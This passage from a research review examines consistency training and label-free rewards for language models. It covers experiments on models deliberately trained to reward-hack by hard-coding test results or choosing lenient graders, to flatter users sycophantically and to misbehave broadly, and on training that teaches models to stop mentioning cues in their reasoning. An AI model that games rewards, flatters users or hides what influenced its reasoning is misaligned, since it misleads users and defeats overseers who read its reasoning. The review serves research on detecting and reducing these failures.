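- For reward hacking, the training examples cheated at harmless tasks, for instance by hard-coding the expected results of a test or choosing the most lenient grader.
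- Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows training on something narrow, in this case subtly risky financial advice. The test asked open questions such as what the model would do as ruler of the world.
- For spurious correlation, restaurant reviews that mentioned "ambiance" were positive in training, and the test reversed the pattern.
- For sycophancy, the models saw about 20 problems on greatest common divisors in which the user proposed a correct answer and the assistant confirmed it. The test used wrong proposals.

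They produced 108 misbehaving models from seven starting models, using five random seeds for each of the five smaller ones (7 to 20 billion parameters) and one for each of the two larger ones (70 billion).

Africa and Mani then put these models through seven kinds of consistency training. In five of them, the model answers new prompts, the method selects or edits the answers, and the model fine-tunes on the result:

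- Self-Confidence samples three answers and keeps the one to which the model gives the highest average log-probability.
- Diverse-Decoding generates three answers by different procedures and keeps the one that a separate ranking model scores highest.
- Multi-View Consistency keeps an answer only if it agrees with the model's answer in at least one other format.
- Self-Refinement has the model revise its own draft.
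- Self-Rewarding has the model score its own answer from 0 to 5, then trains it on the answer with the score attached.

The other two were modified versions of BCT and ACT. According to the paper's appendix, both recompute the clean target at each training step, apparently with the current weights, so the target can change as the model does. Irpan and colleagues instead fixed the target before training.

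The table gives the average change in the rate of each failure, in percentage points, for the smaller models. The first row is the average rate before consistency training.

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Rate before) | 76.1% | 18.0% | 40.3% | 77.6% |
| Self-Confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse-Decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
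| Multi-View Consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-Refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-Rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| BCT | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| ACT | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |

Results varied so much between runs that Africa and Mani rely mainly on how often the failure rate fell. Reward hacking fell in 63% of runs, emergent misalignment in 72%, spurious correlation in 50% and sycophancy in only 25%. Runs with no change are counted with those where the rate rose, so sycophancy didn't necessarily rise in the other 75%. Under BCT, sycophancy fell in 7 of 20 runs, which is compatible with chance, so its increase there is also less certain than the average suggests. Under ACT, it fell in 2 of 20.

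Some figures differ between passages of the paper because they cover different runs. The paper gives the average change in reward hacking under Diverse-Decoding as −27.7 points in one place and −21.5 in another. The first figure covers the 25 runs on smaller models, while the second seems to cover 27 runs, including one on each 70-billion-parameter model. The paper reports 602 runs in total, but its significance tests cover 682 because they include 80 runs each of BCT and ACT, while the total includes only 80 for the two combined.

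In the two largest models, by contrast, reward hacking rose in all ten runs of the five methods that train on selected or edited answers, by an average of 23 points. Emergent misalignment fell in all ten. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models cheat more coherently, so the behaviour survives the training. But the ten runs started from only two reward-hacking models, so they are weak evidence about the effect of model size.

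### Whether the large reductions are improvements

BCT and ACT seem to have seriously damaged the models in this experiment, and a model that can't do a task can't cheat at it either. After training, the BCT models averaged 25.7% on MMLU and the ACT models 28.2%, where guessing gives 25%. Models trained with the other five methods scored about 52%. On GPQA, the BCT and ACT models scored 1.5% and 5.0%, far below guessing, so they probably gave no usable answer most of the time.

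Africa and Mani describe BCT and ACT as trading capability for safety. The judge for the coding tasks had a separate category for failed attempts, so a model that produced broken code would have counted as not cheating. Some of the roughly 50-point drop in reward hacking could therefore be due to training making the model less capable. It is hard to tell how much, partly because the paper's capability tables conflict. In the table grouped by method, the five other methods all average above 50% on MMLU, but in the table grouped by starting model, no average is above 42.1%.

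The safety benchmark results are inconclusive. Average scores on StrongREJECT, which measures how far a model complies with harmful requests, rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training. The main text describes this as a rise in harmful compliance, which fits what the benchmark measures, but a passage in the appendix describes it as a recovery of safety.

### Why sycophancy rose here and fell elsewhere

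Earlier experiments, including those by Han and colleagues, found that consistency training made models less sycophantic. Africa and Mani attribute their different result to the models they started with. An ordinary assistant usually responds soundly to a clean prompt, so training it to match that response reinforces good behaviour. Their models already confirmed most wrong answers, so the responses they learned to match were often sycophantic.

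This explanation works well for the methods that train on selected or edited answers. Africa and Mani inspected these answers and found that the sycophantic ones followed a "rigid template of validation and praise". It works less well for BCT and ACT. The paper's example of a clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 without proposing an answer, so the response has no user opinion to agree with. Another possible explanation is the damage to the models, since a model that can no longer do the arithmetic can't correct the user, and the judge had to classify every response as either agreeing or correcting.

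A comparison of two versions of Llama-3.1-8B is further evidence that the starting point matters. Averaged over the five methods other than BCT and ACT, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base model but fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. Africa and Mani conclude that training on human feedback protects against this effect. Reward hacking fell by about the same amount in both versions, by 16.0 points in the base model and 14.9 in the instruction-tuned one.

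The average increase in sycophancy comes almost entirely from that one base model. The five methods raise sycophancy by an average of 4.1 points across the five smaller models, or 20.5 points in total. The two Llama versions account for 19.6 of those points, leaving an average of about 0.3 for each of the other three models. Two of those three, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, also appear to be base models, so a lack of instruction tuning isn't enough by itself to produce a large increase.

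### When picking the top-scoring answer makes behaviour worse

Several of these methods sample a few answers and train on the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove that this makes the selected answers better or worse depending on whether higher scores go with better or worse behaviour.

Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s is bad, and draw k answers independently from the same distribution. The highest of the k scores is below a value t only if all of them are, so

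P(highest score ≤ t) = P(one score ≤ t)^k ≤ P(one score ≤ t)

Selecting the highest-scoring of k answers shifts scores upward. If η(s) is the probability that an answer with score s is bad, then the selected answer is bad with probability E[η(highest score)]. This expectation rises with k if η never decreases as the score increases, falls with k if η never increases, and stays the same if η is flat.

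The slope also limits how much selection can raise the probability of a bad answer. Suppose this probability rises in a straight line from 45% for the lowest-ranked answers to 55% for the highest. The highest-ranked of k random answers is on average k/(k + 1) of the way up the ranking.

| Answers sampled (k) | Average rank of the selected answer | Chance that it is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50.0% |
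| 3 | 0.75 | 52.5% |
| 16 | 0.94 | 54.4% |

Most of the curves that Africa and Mani measured varied by less than 10 points, so choosing among three answers should barely change how many of the training answers are bad. Such a small change can't account for the 27.7-point fall in reward hacking under Diverse-Decoding. But the proof doesn't strictly cover that method, because its three answers come from different procedures. Self-Refinement, BCT and ACT don't choose the highest-scoring of several samples.

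Africa and Mani also tested how reward hacking on Llama-3.1-8B changed with k, the number of answers to select from. Self-Rewarding reduced reward hacking by 22.0 with k = 1 but by only 7.3 with k = 16. Self-Confidence reduced it by 17.1 with k = 1 and 9.8 with k = 16. With k = 1 there is nothing to select, so the reduction must come from something else, such as the kind of text the model trains on.

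Changing the source of that text had a large effect. When half of the training answers came from an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama, the reduction in reward hacking grew from 19.5 to 39.0. When half came from the stronger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the reduction shrank from 24.9 to 2.4. A stronger reference model doesn't guarantee a better result, though Africa and Mani can only guess why.

The sizes of these effects are unreliable. The paper gives a starting rate of 22.8% for both experiments, which can't fall by 39 percentage points. Elsewhere, it gives a rate of about 76% for the same model and failure. The order of the results may still be informative.

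### Training on a model's own answers without selection

To separate the effect of selection from that of further training, Africa and Mani ran a control called greedy self-training. The model answers each prompt by choosing the most likely word-piece at each step, and is then fine-tuned on all of these answers. They ran the control on four of the smaller models, with 20 runs for each failure.

The control, plain training on the model's own text, reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points, more than Self-Confidence, Multi-View Consistency or Self-Rewarding did. It reduced emergent misalignment by 0.8 points. Most of the selection methods therefore had no clear advantage over the control on these failures, though Diverse-Decoding and BCT reduced reward hacking significantly more.

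Self-training also affects ordinary models. As a control, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on its own clean answers without showing it any cues. This reduced how often Gemma followed the kind of cue used in BCT by two-thirds as much as BCT did. The same control made Llama follow cues more often. Researchers who compare a consistency-trained model only with the untrained model can therefore mistake the effects of self-training for effects of the consistency objective.

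Sycophancy followed a different pattern. It fell by 0.7 points under greedy self-training, the control, but rose by 4 to 8 points under four of the five selection and editing methods. Africa and Mani conclude that selection contributes to the increase, but warn that most of the methods also sample answers at random, which the control does not.

Multi-View Consistency avoids that problem because it also starts from the model's most likely answer and differs mainly in discarding answers that change across formats. On matched runs, it raised sycophancy by 7.2 points more than the control did, the only one of these comparisons to reach significance (p = 0.042). One significant result among several is weak evidence, but it has a plausible explanation. If a sycophantic model confirms the user's answer in every format, a filter for agreement keeps those confirmations and discards less stable responses.

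Africa and Mani explain the overall pattern in a similar way. They think consistency training suppresses brittle behaviour, which changes with the prompt, and strengthens coherent behaviour, which doesn't. As evidence, they compared the training answers from two models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, and found that the answers diverged about ten times more for reward hacking than for sycophancy. This comparison supports the explanation only indirectly, because it measures differences between two models rather than how stable one model's behaviour is across prompts.

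All of these failures came from deliberate fine-tuning, and the sycophancy came from only about 20 examples on one kind of arithmetic problem. A fault that a model picks up over long training may be harder to remove, or may respond differently. Africa and Mani acknowledge that their models may be poor stand-ins for naturally misaligned ones. They didn't test scheming, in which a model deliberately hides its aims, but they expect it to be coherent, so by their account consistency training could strengthen it.

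### Copying the reference's silence about the cue

Even a sound clean response can teach the model not to mention the cue. The model wrote that response without seeing the cue, so the response leaves it out, and BCT trains the model to do the same when it answers the cued prompt. This is a problem when developers read a model's reasoning to find out what influenced it.

Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026, *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*) tested for this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b, with both models reasoning before they answered. They trained the models to resist one kind of cue, an argument for a wrong answer that the user claims to have read somewhere. They then tested six kinds of cue on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark. They counted how many responses mentioned the cue among those where adding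 it had switched the answer to the suggested option.

BCT substantially reduced these mentions in both models, for the trained cue and on average for the five others. In a control run, Imran and colleagues used the clean prompt on both sides of each training pair, and the models still mentioned cues about as often as before. The reduction therefore comes from training on the cued prompt with a response that ignores the cue, not from fine-tuning in general.

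Some answers switch by chance, so the share of switched answers that mention the cue can fall even if the model is just as likely to mention a cue that sways it. Suppose cues sway a model on 20 questions out of 100, and it mentions the cue on 80% of these. On another 5 questions the answer switches by chance, and the model mentions the cue on 20%. Overall, it mentions the cue in 17 of the 25 switched answers, or 68%. If training reduces the 20 to 5 and changes nothing else, the rate falls to 5 out of 10, or 50%.

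This could explain part of the drop on Llama, but probably not the drop on gpt-oss-20b, where mentions of the five untrained cues fell even though BCT didn't significantly reduce the cues' average influence. Imran and colleagues also counted indirect references to a cue as mentions, so a person monitoring the reasoning might have missed some mentions even before training.

### Matching a rate instead of a response

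Imran and colleagues propose Rate Matching Consistency Training (RMCT), which compares only how often the model gives the suggested answer. For each question it samples 128 responses to the cued prompt and 128 to the clean one. Let p_cued and p_clean be the shares that give the suggested answer, and let T be 1 for a response that gives it and 0 for one that doesn't. Each response to the cued prompt earns

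r = −(p_cued − p_clean) × (T − p_cued)

Suppose the model gives the suggested answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. A response with the suggested answer gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other response gets −0.35 × (−0.4) = +0.14. GRPO then makes the suggested answer less likely. If the cued rate drops below the clean rate, the signs reverse, and if the rates are equal, every reward is zero. Training on this reward approximately minimises the squared difference between the two rates.

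The reward depends only on the final answer, so a response that discusses the user's argument and rejects it gets the same reward as one that reaches the same answer without mentioning the argument. Imran and colleagues caution that this doesn't guarantee openness, because if models usually mention the cue when they follow it, training them not to follow it can also make them mention it less.

Their main results were as follows.

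| Model | Outcome | BCT | RMCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Following the trained cue | Fell more | Fell |
| | Following other cues, on average | Fell | Fell about equally |
| | Mentioning other cues, on average | Fell substantially | No significant fall |
| gpt-oss-20b | Following the trained cue | Fell more | Fell |
| | Following other cues, on average | No significant change | Fell |
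| | Mentioning other cues, on average | Fell substantially | Rose |

BCT's weak result on gpt-oss-20b came mainly from one kind of cue, a wrong answer planted in the model's own earlier turn, which influenced the model more after training. RMCT also failed in one respect, because gpt-oss-20b mentioned the trained cue significantly less often after training. Accuracy on clean prompts didn't change significantly under either method, but it was below 20% throughout, so there was little room to detect damage.

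RMCT needs fewer questions than BCT but more compute. It worked with 64 questions, while BCT needed at least 2,000 to have a significant effect. But RMCT used two prompts per question and 128 responses per prompt, for a total of 16,384 responses. BCT used 4,096 training examples, so RMCT took roughly four times the compute. RMCT can also compare several prompts when none of them is clean. Imran and colleagues suggest using it against evaluation gaming, in which a model behaves differently because it recognises a test.

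RMCT lacks BCT's protection against constant answers because its target, the clean rate, can change during training. A model that always chooses the same letter has equal rates with and without the cue. Gupta and colleagues found a partial version of this when they trained Gemma-2-2B-it with RMCT to answer with a single letter. The trained model answered D on 54% of questions that had no cue.

This preference made Gemma look more resistant to cues than it was, because a model that answers D regardless will usually ignore a suggestion of B. Gupta and colleagues therefore counted every wrong answer as following the cue and left out questions where the model's favourite letter was correct. On this stricter count, RMCT removed only 18% of the effect of cues placed just after the answer options, compared with 36% for BCT. On Llama, RMCT still clearly outperformed the other methods on untrained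 cues after a correction for letter preferences, so the drift toward one letter isn't inevitable.

Imran and colleagues described an optional extra reward that holds the clean rate near its starting value, but they didn't use it in their experiments. They expected little drift because they chose the suggested option at random from the wrong answers, and nothing in the clean prompt distinguishes that option from the other wrong answers. Random choice stops the model from learning which wrong answer the cue will suggest, but the model can still learn to favour one letter on every question.

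## Whether a second reward closes the shortcut

A third position, between those of the advocates and the critics, is that consistency is safe to optimise only alongside a second signal on which empty answers score poorly. Phan and colleagues take this view of political balance, and Pres and colleagues propose a version of it, training jointly for helpfulness. How well this works depends on what the second signal measures and how the developer combines it with the first.

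### Adding and multiplying

Suppose one judge scores each response for consistency, c, and another scores it for helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The developer could average the two scores or multiply them.

| Response | c | h | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Good answer | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| Weaker answer | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
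| Refusal with some useful suggestions | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Hedge | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

With the average, the flat refusal loses to the good answer but beats the weaker one. It beats any answer whose two scores add up to less than 1, which is most likely on hard questions. Giving consistency more weight makes this worse. If its weight is w, a real answer beats the refusal only when

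(1 − w)h > w(1 − c)

At w = 0.7, even the good answer loses, by 0.63 to 0.70.

Multiplying the two scores gives a reward of zero to any response that scores zero on helpfulness, so it loses to any answer that scores above zero on both. But the hedge in the last row gets 0.50, more than the good answer. A fully consistent hedge with helpfulness h₀ loses only to answers for which c × h is greater than h₀. Multiplying therefore removes flat refusals, but it removes hedges only if the helpfulness judge marks them down heavily, as in Phan and colleagues' political reward.

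The choice between the product and the average can also matter less than the table suggests. If a GRPO group has seven flat refusals and one good answer, either formula gives the good answer a push of +2.65 and each refusal −0.38, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. If the one real answer is the weaker one, the product gives the same pushes, but the average reverses them, so the real answer gets −2.65. If all eight responses are flat refusals, neither formula gives any push, so even the product can't teach a model to answer a question that it always refuses.

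### Safe-completion training

Phan and colleagues took the multiplied form from Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), whose paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to handle sensitive requests. The first score in that paper measures safety instead of consistency, so its results are evidence about the formula but not about consistency training. The work still started from an inconsistency in an earlier OpenAI model, o3, which had learned to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent. For example, o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting a firework composition, then refused a slightly different wording that asked for the same information.

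Safe-completion training judges the response instead of the request. In the reinforcement learning stage, each response to a safety-related prompt earns

r = h × s

The safety score s is 1 for a response that follows the content policy, 0 for a severe violation and in between for a borderline one. The helpfulness score h can be high either because the response does what the user asked or because it explains a refusal well and offers useful alternatives. Some refusals are therefore meant to earn a good reward. If a direct answer would score 1.0 on helpfulness but only 0.4 on safety, a refusal with alternatives that scores 0.5 on helpfulness and 1.0 on safety earns a higher reward, 0.5 compared with 0.4.

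Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The controlled pair shared an architecture and training recipe and differed only in safety training. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways. Three to five people rated each pair of responses on 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Pair | Training | Rated safe | Rated more helpful |
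|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| | Safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
| Released models | Refusal (o3) | 85% | 32% |
| | Safe-completion (GPT-5 Thinking) | 90% | 56% |

A model judge gave similar results on about 9,000 prompts. In the controlled pair, safety improved on dual-use requests, where the user's intent is unclear, and stayed about level elsewhere, except for a small drop on openly malicious requests about illicit activity. Yuan and colleagues think this drop consists mostly of less serious failures. On a separate set of 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses could have led to moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

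In the controlled pair, helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 4. A flat refusal scores 1, a refusal with safety information scores 2, and one with concrete alternatives scores 3. Most of that gain could have come from more constructive refusals, which the reward encouraged.

These experiments support safe-completion training as a whole over refusal training, because the fine-tuning examples used before reinforcement learning changed along with the reward. They don't compare multiplying the rewards with adding them. Phan and colleagues don't make that comparison either, so the case for multiplying rests on the arithmetic.

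### Labels from another wording or an older copy

Majority-vote training needs a different kind of remedy because models trained this way typically fail by giving a fixed answer, such as "0", instead of refusing. The three versions of *Co-rewarding* keep the majority vote but change where the votes come from.

The first version uses two wordings of each question. Qwen3-32B, a separate model, writes the second. The model in training answers each wording eight times. The most common answer to the reworded question serves as the label for responses to the original, and vice versa. A response of "0" to one wording gets no reward unless "0" is also the most common answer to the other.

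The second version keeps a slow-moving copy of the model, called the teacher, whose votes provide the labels. After each step, the teacher's weights become

teacher = α × teacher + (1 − α) × student

with α rising from 0.99 to 0.9999 over the run. If the student collapsed while α was 0.99, it would make up about 63% of this average after 100 more steps. With α at 0.9999, it would make up only 1%. A student that starts answering "0" therefore goes unrewarded for a long time, because the teacher still votes for sensible answers.

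The third version combines the two, with the teacher's vote on each wording serving as the label for the student's responses to the other.

The table gives percent accuracy after training on DAPO-14k, an English version of the hard collection on which plain majority voting had collapsed.

| Source of labels | Qwen3-8B: MATH-500 | AMC | Qwen3-4B: MATH-500 | AMC | Llama-3.2-3B: MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
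| (Before training) | 72.4 | 20.9 | 71.2 | 21.1 | 39.2 | 10.5 |
| True answers | 86.6 | 61.8 | 83.6 | 52.9 | 49.4 | 25.9 |
| Majority vote | 78.6 | 50.0 | 73.4 | 40.8 | 42.8 | 17.6 |
| Reworded question | 78.4 | 51.2 | 73.8 | 43.8 | 46.0 | 20.9 |
| Slow-moving teacher | 80.6 | 54.4 | 77.8 | 48.5 | 49.8 | 19.7 |
| Both | 81.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 49.0 | 48.6 | 21.8 |

On AMC, Qwen3-8B improved 82% as much with the teacher as with true answers, compared with 71% for majority voting. The majority-vote figures seem to come from checkpoints before the collapse, so the table probably understates the difference at the end of training.

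Some of the paper's most striking results are on GSM8K, where Qwen3-8B reached 94.0% when trained with the teacher version and only 87.2% when trained with true answers. Before training, the model scored 27.8% on these school problems but 72.4% on the much harder MATH-500. It could evidently do the mathematics already, so much of the GSM8K gain probably came from learning to present its answers properly.

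Rewording alone did not reliably prevent collapse. Training stayed stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO-14k, which the paper tentatively attributes to MATH questions being easier to rephrase in varied ways. Rewording also leaves the shortcut open because the same weights answer both wordings. A drift toward "0" on one carries over to the other, and a model that answers "0" to everything still earns full reward. The reward lacks a correction for agreement on unrelated questions, such as the one Dasgupta and Ghosh use.

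The paper attributes the first version's advantage over majority voting to cross-labelling. A control run used majority voting on the original and reworded questions together. On Qwen3-8B trained on MATH, the control scored 80.2% on MATH-500 and 93.5% on GSM8K, while cross-labelling scored 81.2% and 93.7%. Most of the improvement on GSM8K therefore came from having more questions. For Llama-3.2-3B, cross-labelling scored two points higher than the control on MATH-500 and one point lower on GSM8K.

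The teacher version stayed stable on every training set, and its labels became more accurate during training. Freezing the teacher, which makes it a fixed reference like BCT's, kept label accuracy nearly flat and lowered Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 from 80.6% to 78.0%. A developer who lets the teacher update therefore gives up some protection against drift in exchange for labels that improve. The published curves cover only about 300 steps, and nothing in the reward prevents the teacher from eventually following a student that collapses slowly.

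### Votes that need a proof

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, argue that agreement across wordings usually delays reward hacking without preventing it. Their method uses the vote only to nominate an answer, which then has to pass a check outside the model:

1. Sample eight responses to a mathematics problem and find the most common answer.
2. Translate the problem and that answer into Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.
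3. Check that the translation means the same as the original, then search for a proof.
4. If a proof succeeds, give 1 to the responses with that answer and 0 to the rest.

Checking only one answer per question saves compute. A model that answers "0" to everything should earn a reward only on problems where 0 can pass the check.

No proof may turn up even when the answer is right, because the translation or the search can fail. For these cases, Chen and colleagues designed a fallback reward called ResZero. Let α be the share of responses that gave the unproven majority answer. For each other response, let z be the share of the remaining minority responses that agree with it, and let ū be the average of z over the minority. The rewards are

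- for the majority: −cα + cα²
- for the minority: α(z − ū) + cα²

where c is a small constant, set to 0.01 in the experiments. The rewards in a group always add up to zero.

Suppose four of eight responses say A, three say B and one says C, and no proof of A turns up. Each B response agrees with two of the other three minority responses, so z is 2/3 for each B response and 0 for the C response, and ū is 0.5.

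| Answer | Responses | Reward | Push under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (unproven majority) | 4 | −0.0025 | −0.02 |
| B | 3 | +0.0858 | +0.84 |
| C | 1 | −0.2475 | −2.42 |

Training barely penalises A, promotes B, the runner-up, and strongly penalises C, although nothing shows that B is right or that C is wrong. If seven responses agree on an unproven answer and one differs, the one that differs gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, the reverse of majority voting. This helps break up a false consensus, but it also penalises a right answer that the system failed to prove.

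Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 MATH problems. The table gives average scores across nine tests of mathematics, programming, instruction-following and general knowledge. The last four rows all use the proof check and differ only in what happens when it fails.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
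| True answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Vote on a reworded question | 34.7 | 30.5 | 41.3 |
| Proof, otherwise ResZero | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Proof, otherwise no reward | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Proof, otherwise reward a random answer | 30.1 | 27.8 | 37.0 |
| Proof, otherwise reward the majority | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |

On average, models trained with JURY-RL scored as well as models trained on true answers. They also kept giving varied answers throughout training, while models trained with majority voting soon gave only one answer per problem. The largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, still did better on the hardest contests when trained on true answers, scoring 18.3% on AIME 2024 compared with 13.8% after JURY-RL.

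The reward in the last row is identical to plain majority voting under Chen and colleagues' own formula, because the majority answer earns 1 whether or not a proof turns up. The gaps of more than four and seven points between them on the two Qwen models must come from chance or from some difference between the runs that the formula doesn't capture. This is reason for caution about their conclusion that rewarding an unproven majority speeds up collapse even compared with plain majority voting. If the same reward can give such different results, differences of one or two points elsewhere in the table are weak evidence, including ResZero's average advantage of 1.3 points over giving no reward.

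The proof check can also be wrong. Lean verifies that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but a model has to translate the problem into that statement and can make mistakes. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers that passed the check were right, and 88.0% of the right answers passed. A model judge accepted more of the right answers (96.1%), but only 75.9% of the answers it accepted were right. Given Wilson and colleagues' results, a translator that repeatedly made the same wrong answer provable would be more dangerous than one that failed at random.

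### Consistency as the added reward

*CLARITY* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reverses the arrangement by starting with a reward for correct answers and adding one for consistency, using multiple-choice exams in law and medicine. In a pilot study on law questions, rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy, but the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted their final answer rose from 7% to 31%. For example, a model might argue against every option and then choose one.

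To correct this, a small language model reads the reasoning and lists the options the reasoning supports. The response loses a point if the list doesn't match its final answer or if the reasoning contains no clear verdicts. Judging this way requires no knowledge of law or medicine, so it takes little compute, but it can't distinguish careful reasoning from a thin justification.

The two smallest judges missed most contradictions. Measured against the verdicts of DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, a judge with 0.5 billion parameters caught 21% of them, one with 1.5 billion caught 40%, and one with 7 billion caught 94%. When Lin and colleagues trained a model with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, its reasoning became simpler and more superficial. A checker built from fixed text patterns did even worse, cutting accuracy by 11.4% and leading to short responses written to fit the patterns.

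Even the 7-billion judge wasn't enough by itself. When it supplied the consistency reward from the beginning, the model learned to write much shorter responses that discussed the options in general terms instead of one at a time. Brief reasoning gives the judge little to object to. Lin and colleagues therefore split the training in two:

- In the first stage, which uses only 500 questions, the model earns a reward for discussing the options one by one, whether or not its answer is right.
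- In the second, that requirement ends. The model earns 1 for choosing exactly the right options and loses 1 for contradicting itself.

Vague responses became rarer in the first stage, then gradually returned in the second stage before levelling off. Lin and colleagues interpret this as the model learning to save detailed analysis for questions that need it.

The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over law and medicine. The last row adds a method that recombines easy questions into harder ones.

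| Training | Correct | Consistent | Correct and consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 61.1 | 75.3 | 51.4 |
| With two-stage consistency training | 59.3 | 91.6 | 56.0 |
| With harder questions as well | 61.3 | 91.8 | 58.9 |

The paper's abstract describes the 7.5% gain in the last column as an improvement "in final accuracy", but the share of correct answers barely changed, and without the harder questions it fell slightly. The subtitle's claim that consistency alone can teach a model is also too strong, since the second stage uses the answer key. Legal and medical experts who rated 50 responses per field preferred the full method, but only by 0.1 to 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

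Making the reasoning more consistent also made wrong answers harder to spot. On the law questions, the model trained only on correct answers got 878 wrong, and its reasoning contradicted its choice on 365 of them, or 42%. The model trained with CLARITY got 922 wrong but contradicted itself on only 82 of those, or 9%. A reader who treats contradictions as a warning would catch far fewer of the second model's mistakes. Training a model to agree across two wordings has the same drawback.

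### Whether a second score is another proxy

Critics can object that every added score is one more proxy for a model to exploit. Evidence for this includes CLARITY's small judges and the hedged response that wins when the two scores are multiplied. Defenders can reply that a response now has to exploit both scores at once, and that few will. For example, a refusal satisfies a consistency judge but not a competent helpfulness judge.

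That reply is less reassuring under strong optimisation. Suppose that 1% of a model's responses are confident fabrications that score 1.0 with each judge, while its honest answers have a product of 0.42. The odds of a fabrication then rise by a factor of exp(0.58/β), according to the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty.

| β | Fabrications at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% |
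| 0.1 | 77% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% |

At β = 0.05, even fabrications that began as one response in 10,000 would grow to more than 90% of responses. A second proxy gives lasting protection only if almost no empty or false responses score well on both, and two judges built from similar language models may well miss the same faults.

The remedies therefore differ mainly in whether they bring in information that the model's own answers don't contain.

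| Remedy | Outside information about correctness | What can still earn a high reward |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by judged helpfulness | Little, unless the judge checks facts | Persuasive wrong answers |
| Labels from a reworded question | None | One fixed answer to everything |
| Labels from a slow-moving teacher | None | One fixed answer, once the teacher gives it too |
| JURY-RL | A proof checker | Wrong answers that a faulty translation makes provable |
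| CLARITY | The answer key | Correct guesses with thin justifications |

*Co-rewarding* makes collapse harder to reach but adds no evidence about which answers are right. If the original model is confidently wrong about a question, its teacher and its answers to a reworded version will usually be wrong too. A helpfulness judge adds outside information about whether a response does the task at all, which is enough to rule out a flat refusal as a shortcut. Only the proof checker and the answer key can penalise an error the model makes every time.

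Proof checkers and answer keys are hard to get where developers most want to train on consistency. A proof checker needs a problem that can be stated formally, and a developer who has an answer key has much less reason to use a label-free reward. Open-ended advice and political questions may have neither, so the second reward has to come from a judge that scores the substance of responses. That judge protects against the shortcut only as long as the model doesn't find responses that the judge overrates.
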